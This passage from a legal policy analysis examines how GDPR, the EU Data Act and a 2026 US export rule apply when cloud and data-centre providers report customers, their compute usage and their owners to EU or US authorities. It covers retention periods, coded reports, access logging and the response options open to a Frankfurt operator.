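The rights in Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR belong to the people whose data the report contains, such as the engineer who manages the account, so the GDPR does not entitle a company to know that its provider has reported it. Article 13 covers data the provider collects directly from the engineer, and Article 14 covers data it gets from someone else, such as the employer. Article 15 lets the engineer ask what data the provider holds and who has received them. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the CJEU held that a person who asks is normally entitled to the recipients' identities, not just a category such as "public authorities".

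A report that names a company's staff is therefore difficult to keep secret from the company. An engineer could ask the cloud company who had received his login records, learn that the AI Office had them, and tell his employer. The legislature could prevent this with a restriction under Article 23, but the restriction would have to be necessary and proportionate.

That would be hard to show for routine quarterly reports, because every large customer would know about them from the law itself and the provider could explain them when the customer signed up. The U.S. Department of Commerce seems to have expected some openness too. It included notifying customers about disclosure in its definition of an identification programme, but the detailed requirements did not set out when or how to notify them.

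Secrecy is easier to justify when an authority suspects a particular developer. EU law forbids banks from warning customers that they have reported a suspicious transaction, since the customers could move the money within minutes. The risk is smaller with a developer, which can't delete its cloud provider's bills, but it could delete its own training logs or move the rest of the run to another provider. A law could let the authority delay the notice for, say, three months, and require a judge's approval to extend the delay. Once the authority had secured the evidence, there would usually be little reason to keep the report from the people named in it.

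### How long is long enough?

The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. TechGDPR's *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act* contrasts this with the AI Act's long retention periods for system documentation, which apply to non-personal records. A customer report contains both personal and non-personal data, so a single retention period will probably be too long for some items or too short for others.

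The January 2024 draft required providers to keep identity records, including login records, for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, and set no maximum. Because the two years start only when the customer leaves, providers would have to keep a long-term customer's early records for much longer. Suppose a developer with 200 engineers opens an account in January 2025 and closes it in January 2035. At about 4,200 logins a month, the provider would have about 504,000 login records by then and would have to keep them all until at least January 2037, including those of an engineer who left in the first month.

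SB 1047 required operators to keep records of their actions under the bill for seven years. A record of what an operator asked about a customer's purpose, and how the customer answered, could still be useful after that time. The bill separately required operators to keep login records, apparently without setting a period.

Neither text had to comply with the GDPR. If a European law copied them, the open-ended retention of login records would be the hardest part to defend. The length of the other periods seems less of a problem, because EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to keep customer files for five years after the relationship ends. But that law also generally requires banks to delete the personal data afterwards.

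The time limits for fines are a more useful guide for an authority. The European Commission has five years to fine a developer of a general-purpose model, counted from the offence or, if the offence is a continuing one, from when it stops. An information request or another investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court. This is a good reason to keep the chip-hours and the company's name for about five years, but it doesn't justify keeping every engineer's logins for as long.

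### A design with coded reports

An authority could restrict access further by hiding customers' names from most of its own staff. In this design, which no current law uses, a small registration unit gives each large customer a random code. Every provider that serves the customer uses that code in its quarterly reports, along with the chip-hours and the region. The analysts who read the reports see the code but not the name. The registration unit keeps the list of companies behind the codes and tells the analysts which codes belong to developers that have notified the Commission.

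Suppose three providers report 3 million, 3 million and 2.5 million H100-hours for the same code. The total of 8.5 million could produce about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough to pass the EU threshold, though no provider supplied enough on its own. If each provider had used its own code, the analysts would have missed this total.

The code has to be random. If a provider derived it from the company's registration number using a public scrambling formula, an analyst could identify the company by applying the formula to every number in the company register and looking for a match.

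The code protects the customer's plans from careless or dishonest analysts, but an analyst who doesn't know that a code belongs to a weather service may waste time on a harmless customer. Because a customer could use several shell companies, the registration unit would have to ask companies it doesn't recognise for their owners' names and link the codes of those with the same owner. The code hides very little about the largest customers, since anyone in the field could guess who rents 300,000 H100-equivalents at one site.

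#### Releasing a name

The law would list the grounds on which the unit may reveal a company's name to the analysts. One ground would be when a company's total is above the threshold and there has been no notification, as in the example. Others could be a serious incident involving the developer's model, or a large gap between its declared training compute and its chip-hours. Two officials would have to approve each release and record the ground.

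This prevents an analyst from looking up a company out of curiosity or to trade on the information. It might delay an inquiry by a day or two, which hardly matters for a quarterly report. After an incident, that delay could matter a great deal, so one official should be able to release the name immediately, with a review the next day.

#### Recording who looked

The system would log each time someone opened a report or requested a name, and a person outside the team would check the log. If an official looked up six developers the week before buying shares in a chip company, the log would include those lookups. The reviewer would catch the official only if they had time to read the log, and this would not undo the harm. Reviewing logs also takes staff away from supervision.

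The log contains personal data about the officials. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a bank's customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The CJEU held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but generally not who they were if they had acted on the bank's instructions. An engineer named in a report could expect similar information from the AI authority, subject to any lawful delay.

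#### Deletion dates

The authority would give each kind of record its own deletion date.

| Record | When to delete it | Why keep it until then |
|---|---|---|
| Login records obtained for an inquiry | Six months after the inquiry closes | Someone may challenge the result |
| Name of the account manager | When the provider names a new one, or a year after the last report | The authority may have questions |
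| Owners' names | Two years after the last report | The owner may return with another company |
| Chip-hours and code | Five years after the quarter ends | The Commission may still impose a fine |
| Company behind the code | With the last chip-hours for that code | The authority needs it to interpret the figures |
| Access log | A year after the record it concerns | Somebody may complain of misuse |

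Shorter retention periods limit how much data a hacker could steal or an official could misuse, but they also mean that old evidence is deleted. A developer that never notifies its model is probably committing a continuing offence, so the Commission could still fine it long after the authority had deleted the chip-hour records that proved the case. The authority should therefore pause deletion for any code with a total above the threshold and no notification, and for any record it is using in open proceedings. It would have to review those pauses regularly, or it could end up keeping the records of a few unresolved cases permanently.

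## Can data held in Europe be reported to a foreign government?

The operator of a data centre in the EU can usually tell an American company which of the centre's customers have Chinese parent companies, because that is information about companies, not individuals. To name the people who own those customers, the operator needs a legal basis and a lawful way to send the data to the United States, and sending the same names directly to the American government is harder.

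The November 2026 export rule has made this a practical problem. Suppose a German company has 16,000 H100s in a Frankfurt data centre and rents them to 40 business customers. Three of the customers have Chinese parent companies and rent 200, 150 and 100 chips. When the German company orders 4,000 more chips from an American supplier, the supplier's compliance staff send a questionnaire asking for each customer's name, capacity, purpose and ultimate parent company, and for the name, nationality and country of residence of any individual owner.

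### What the supplier needs to know

Law firms describe the supplier's duty differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the supplier needs "sufficient information" about how the data centre screens its customers, which a description of the screening procedures might satisfy. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the supplier must ask whether the customers are restricted companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) also says the supplier needs information about the customers themselves. None of these descriptions clearly requires a full customer list.

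The firms also disagree about individual owners. Jones Day counts a company as restricted if individuals in a restricted country own or control it. Katten and WilmerHale look only at where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. On their reading, an independent Berlin start-up isn't restricted even if a Shanghai resident owns 60% of it. The supplier would still want to know about that owner, because the rule requires checks for "any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons" in restricted countries, as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

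The questions can go further down the chain. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says data centres must identify the parties, technologies, end uses and access arrangements involved. Suppliers may also add their own conditions. Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

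BIS does not automatically receive the answers, but American export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years and produce them when BIS asks, so officials may read what the data centre writes. According to Katten, the supplier's report to BIS under the exemption for recommender systems includes the customer's identity, the TPP supplied and the supplier's checks.

### Personal data and the legal basis

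In this questionnaire, only the details of individual owners and named contacts are personal data. Removing an owner's name may not make the data anonymous, since "a Chinese national owns 60% of this company" still identifies one person if the company register lists him.

Because the supplier's duty comes from American law, the data centre has to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for sending data. It has a commercial interest in getting its chips, but it has to justify each item of data it sends.

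That is difficult for most of the 40 customers. If a German family owns a customer, the supplier needs to know only that nobody in a restricted country owns or controls it, not the family's names. The Shanghai resident's details are more relevant, but disclosing them could also harm him more, since an American official might take an interest in him or the data centre might drop his company. The data centre should tell him about the disclosure, preferably when it first collects ownership details.

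Katten recommends that contracts include audit rights and ban resale to restricted companies. In Europe, the audit clause needs limits, because an auditor who opens customers' stored files may see personal data that the data centre can't disclose without the customer's instructions. Checking the capacity allocated to each customer reveals mainly company data.

### Sending the owners' names to the United States

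Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Forwarding the names to the supplier's American headquarters is such a transfer, but giving them to its German subsidiary is not.

The easiest route is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies promise to follow a set of data protection principles. The European Commission decided in 2023 that companies in the framework protect personal data adequately. The decision covers only recipients that have joined, so the data centre has to check whether its supplier has joined (Delphi, *Trump V. Slaughter*, 2026). The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

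A supplier that belongs to the framework can still show BIS its file, because the framework's principles let participants depart from them as far as necessary to meet American legal requirements.

#### Will the framework last?

The CJEU struck down both of the framework's predecessors, and this one is also at some risk. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The 2023 decision relied partly on the independence of the FTC, which enforces the companies' promises. Alliancy's *EU-Etats-Unis*, a French opinion column, counts 259 mentions of the FTC in that decision.

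The EDPB asked the Commission on 31 July to examine the ruling's effect. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the framework stays in force unless the Commission amends or withdraws its decision or a court invalidates it. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference in November that the matter was under "ongoing assessment", and that the American ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. The data centre would be relying on a company's commercial promises, so that distinction is not very reassuring for it.

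Two challenges could end the framework. The EU's General Court dismissed a case brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, and his appeal to the CJEU is pending. The General Court assessed American protection as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision, according to Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*, so its judgment does not address what *Slaughter* changed. Max Schrems, whose cases ended the two earlier frameworks, was drafting a challenge to this one, Duball reports.

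Alliancy warns that a court's invalidation would take effect without a transition period. The data centre could prepare by also signing standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the Commission under Article 46 of the GDPR. It would have to assess whether American law prevents the supplier from complying with them. The supplier would have to check that any government demand for the data was lawful, disclose as little as possible, and, where the law allows, tell the data centre about the demand.

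In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without a valid transfer mechanism. A cloud provider that sent only a few owners' names this way would presumably be fined much less, but the legal maximum is the same.

### What if BIS asks the data centre directly?

Suppose BIS orders the Frankfurt company directly, instead of going through the supplier, to name its customers' owners. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Article 48 does not rule out transfers on the other grounds in Chapter V.

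The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain how to handle a foreign authority's demand for data. According to Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, the request is not in itself a legal basis for using the data or a ground for transferring it. The company needs both. An international agreement can provide them, but the guidelines also allow a company to rely on other provisions of the GDPR.

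The EU-US mutual legal assistance agreement probably wouldn't cover a routine BIS survey. Administrative authorities can get help under it when they are investigating with a view to a criminal prosecution or referral, but not when they expect neither. A case against a suspected chip smuggler could qualify, and the request would then go through the German authorities, who could obtain the records under German law.

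The Data Privacy Framework doesn't cover these reports either, because it applies to transfers to companies that have joined it, not to government agencies. Without an agreement or other safeguards, the data centre needs an exception under Article 49 of the GDPR.

| Exception in Article 49 | Could it cover disclosure to BIS? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes, if the owner himself agrees freely after learning the risks; his company can't agree for him |
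| Important reasons of public interest | Only if EU or German law recognises the interest; an American policy is not enough |
| Legal claims | Possibly, for a particular licence application or a defence against penalties |
| Compelling legitimate interests | As a last resort, for a one-off transfer about a few people; the data centre must inform them and the data protection authority |

The exception for legal claims may matter most. An application to BIS for a licence to serve Chinese customers might have to name an individual owner. Under the EDPB's 2018 guidelines on Article 49, this exception can cover an application for merger approval abroad. An export licence application looks similar, but no court or regulator appears to have extended the exception to one. Even if the exception applies, the data centre may send only the data necessary for the application.

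The public interest exception is less promising, although EU law recognises an interest in stopping the spread of weapons. BIS cites weapons of mass destruction among its reasons for the rule. A request about a suspected weapons programme might qualify, but a request to identify the owners of 40 ordinary businesses would not.

Article 48 probably doesn't apply to the supplier's questionnaire, because the supplier is not an authority and BIS has not ordered the data centre to disclose anything. The ordinary transfer rules still apply. The EDPB's final guidelines also cover cases where a parent company abroad receives an official request and then asks its European subsidiary for the data. The Frankfurt company has no parent abroad. If an American group owned it, BIS could send its demand to headquarters, and the German subsidiary would need its own grounds for passing on the names.

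### Capacity figures and the Data Act

The EU's Data Act might protect the customers' capacity figures, which the GDPR doesn't. Article 32 of the Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with EU or national law.

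The article treats foreign orders much as Article 48 of the GDPR does, making them enforceable if they rest on an international agreement. If there is no agreement and obeying would risk breaking EU or national law, the provider may hand over the data only when three conditions are met:

- the foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by identifying a suspect;
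- a court in that country can review the provider's objections;
- that court can take account of the interests that EU law protects.

An order to report the computing capacity of every customer in Frankfurt would probably fail the first condition, while an order about a single company suspected of diverting chips might meet all three. The provider can ask the competent national authority for an opinion, and may refuse the order if it gets no reply within a month. If it complies, it must disclose only the minimum and normally warn the customer first.

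#### Is the supplier's question government access?

On a narrow reading, a supplier's question is not government access, even if a foreign law prompted it. The supplier is a private company deciding whether to make a sale, and the data centre can refuse to answer without disobeying any order. If every question prompted by a foreign law counted as government access, a European exporter could hardly fill in an ordinary end-use form.

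The opposing argument relies on the duty to *prevent* access, which is wider than a duty to refuse orders. American law requires the supplier to ask the data centre for its figures and keep the answers, which BIS can inspect. A data centre that knows this can foresee that its figures may reach BIS. The argument would be much stronger if BIS had told the supplier to obtain a particular customer's records, because the supplier would then in effect be collecting them for the government.

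The narrow reading seems right for a general questionnaire, but no court or regulator appears to have decided the point. Even on the wide reading, the restriction applies only if the disclosure conflicts with another EU or national rule. The most likely conflict is with trade secret law, since the contract may require the data centre to keep a customer's capacity confidential. If the customer agrees to the disclosure, that conflict largely disappears.

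It is also uncertain which data centres Article 32 covers. The article applies to non-personal data that providers of "data processing services" hold in the EU, which on its face includes their own billing records. The Data Act defines these services as giving customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that they can quickly take up and release. An ordinary IaaS provider meets this definition, but a company that leases a fixed cluster to one customer for three years may not, and a landlord that provides only space and electricity almost certainly doesn't.

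### The 2024 proposal would have asked for more

The January 2024 draft would have put a German reseller of American cloud capacity in a harder position than the Frankfurt data centre, because the reseller's reports on foreign customers' training runs would have reached the US Commerce Department through its American provider.

The Data Privacy Framework might have covered the transfer from the reseller to the American provider. But the reseller could hardly have argued that it was answering a commercial question, since the report's only purpose was to inform the Commerce Department. It would also have had to justify sending German engineers' login records, which are not needed to answer the 2026 questionnaire. The penalties are similar in that the reseller risked losing its supply of computing capacity and the data centre risks losing its supply of chips.

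### Cloud services for European governments

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which could make foreign demands for data a problem for cloud companies with public-sector customers. The proposal says that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and warns that foreign laws mandating access to data may conflict with EU law. The Act would require public bodies to assess their risks and buy cloud services at one of four assurance levels. The legal news site Mondaq describes the requirements for each level.

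| Level | Main demands | Position of foreign-controlled providers | Expected share of public workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Open, if no foreign authority can require them to report unexploited security flaws | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff also in the EU; security certification; a full list of software components | Open, if they prevent foreign access to customer data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls | About 20% |
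| 3 | EU ownership and control | Closed, unless the Commission recognises their home country | The remainder, about 9% |
| 4 | EU control of all software components; a higher security certificate | Closed | About 1% |

The condition on trade controls at Level 2 is hard to reconcile with the BIS rule, which applies to American chips wherever they are and whoever owns them. The rule also applies to servers built in Europe because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the usual exception for foreign products with a small American component is unavailable when the supplier knows of a restricted use. Taken literally, the condition could keep an American-controlled provider out of Level 2 for using American chips. The German company in Frankfurt would not face that condition, even though the BIS rule would apply to it equally.

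EU lawmakers could solve this by limiting the condition to controls that might interrupt the service or expose customer data. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawmakers should also say whether "customer data" includes a provider's records about its customers. If it does, a foreign-controlled provider at Level 2 might have to refuse the supplier's questionnaire.

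### How the data centre can answer

The data centre has four main options, and can combine the first three.

| Answer | Under EU law | Under the BIS rule | Not yet decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name customers that agreed to it in their contracts | Deals with confidentiality; individual owners need separate treatment | The fullest answer | Whether an owner's consent is free if his company would otherwise lose its chips |
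| Give totals only | No personal data; little risk to trade secrets if several customers make up each total | Can show that restricted customers are below the limit | Whether totals without names are "sufficient information" |
| Certify that no restricted customer exists | No personal data, but a promise about future customers can raise other problems | Probably persuasive if the data centre also describes its checks | How much checking a supplier must do before relying on it |
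| Refuse | Lawful, since no EU rule requires an answer | A red flag, and the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt | Whether evidence from elsewhere could resolve it |

A consent clause works best in new contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give data centre operators the information they need, and that customers may also have to change their contracts with their own clients. If a customer refuses to add a consent clause, its confidentiality clause still applies, so the operator may have to leave that customer out of any answers that name customers.

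The Frankfurt company can't certify that it has no restricted customers, because it has three. Even a company with none should be careful with the wording in Germany, where section 7 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance forbids declarations by which a company takes part in a boycott of another country. A statement that no current customer has a Chinese parent is probably safe, because it only reports a fact. A promise never to serve Chinese companies is much riskier, because it goes further than the American rule, which requires a licence above a limit rather than banning all such customers.

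If the company refused to answer, it would protect its customers' information but probably not get its 4,000 chips, though it would keep the 16,000 it has. If a European regulator told data centres in general not to answer, the dispute could grow, since BIS has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Greenberg Traurig lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. BIS has not said that it would treat enforcing data protection law as tolerating evasion.

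Reporting a total without customer names looks like the best first response. The three Chinese-owned customers together rent 450 H100s, about 7.1 million TPP. It is unclear from the rule whether BIS adds separate customers together, but they are below the limit either way. The company could give the supplier this total, describe how it checks ownership, and promise to notify the supplier before the total passes 12 million TPP. If the supplier doubted the figure, a European auditor could inspect the customer list and confirm the total without sending any names to the United States.

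This would stop working if one of the three customers asked for another 600 chips. The total would rise to about 16.6 million TPP, and if BIS does add customers together, the Frankfurt company would need a licence. It would then have to tell BIS who the customers were, after getting their agreement if its contracts required that, and find a ground in Article 49 for naming any individual.
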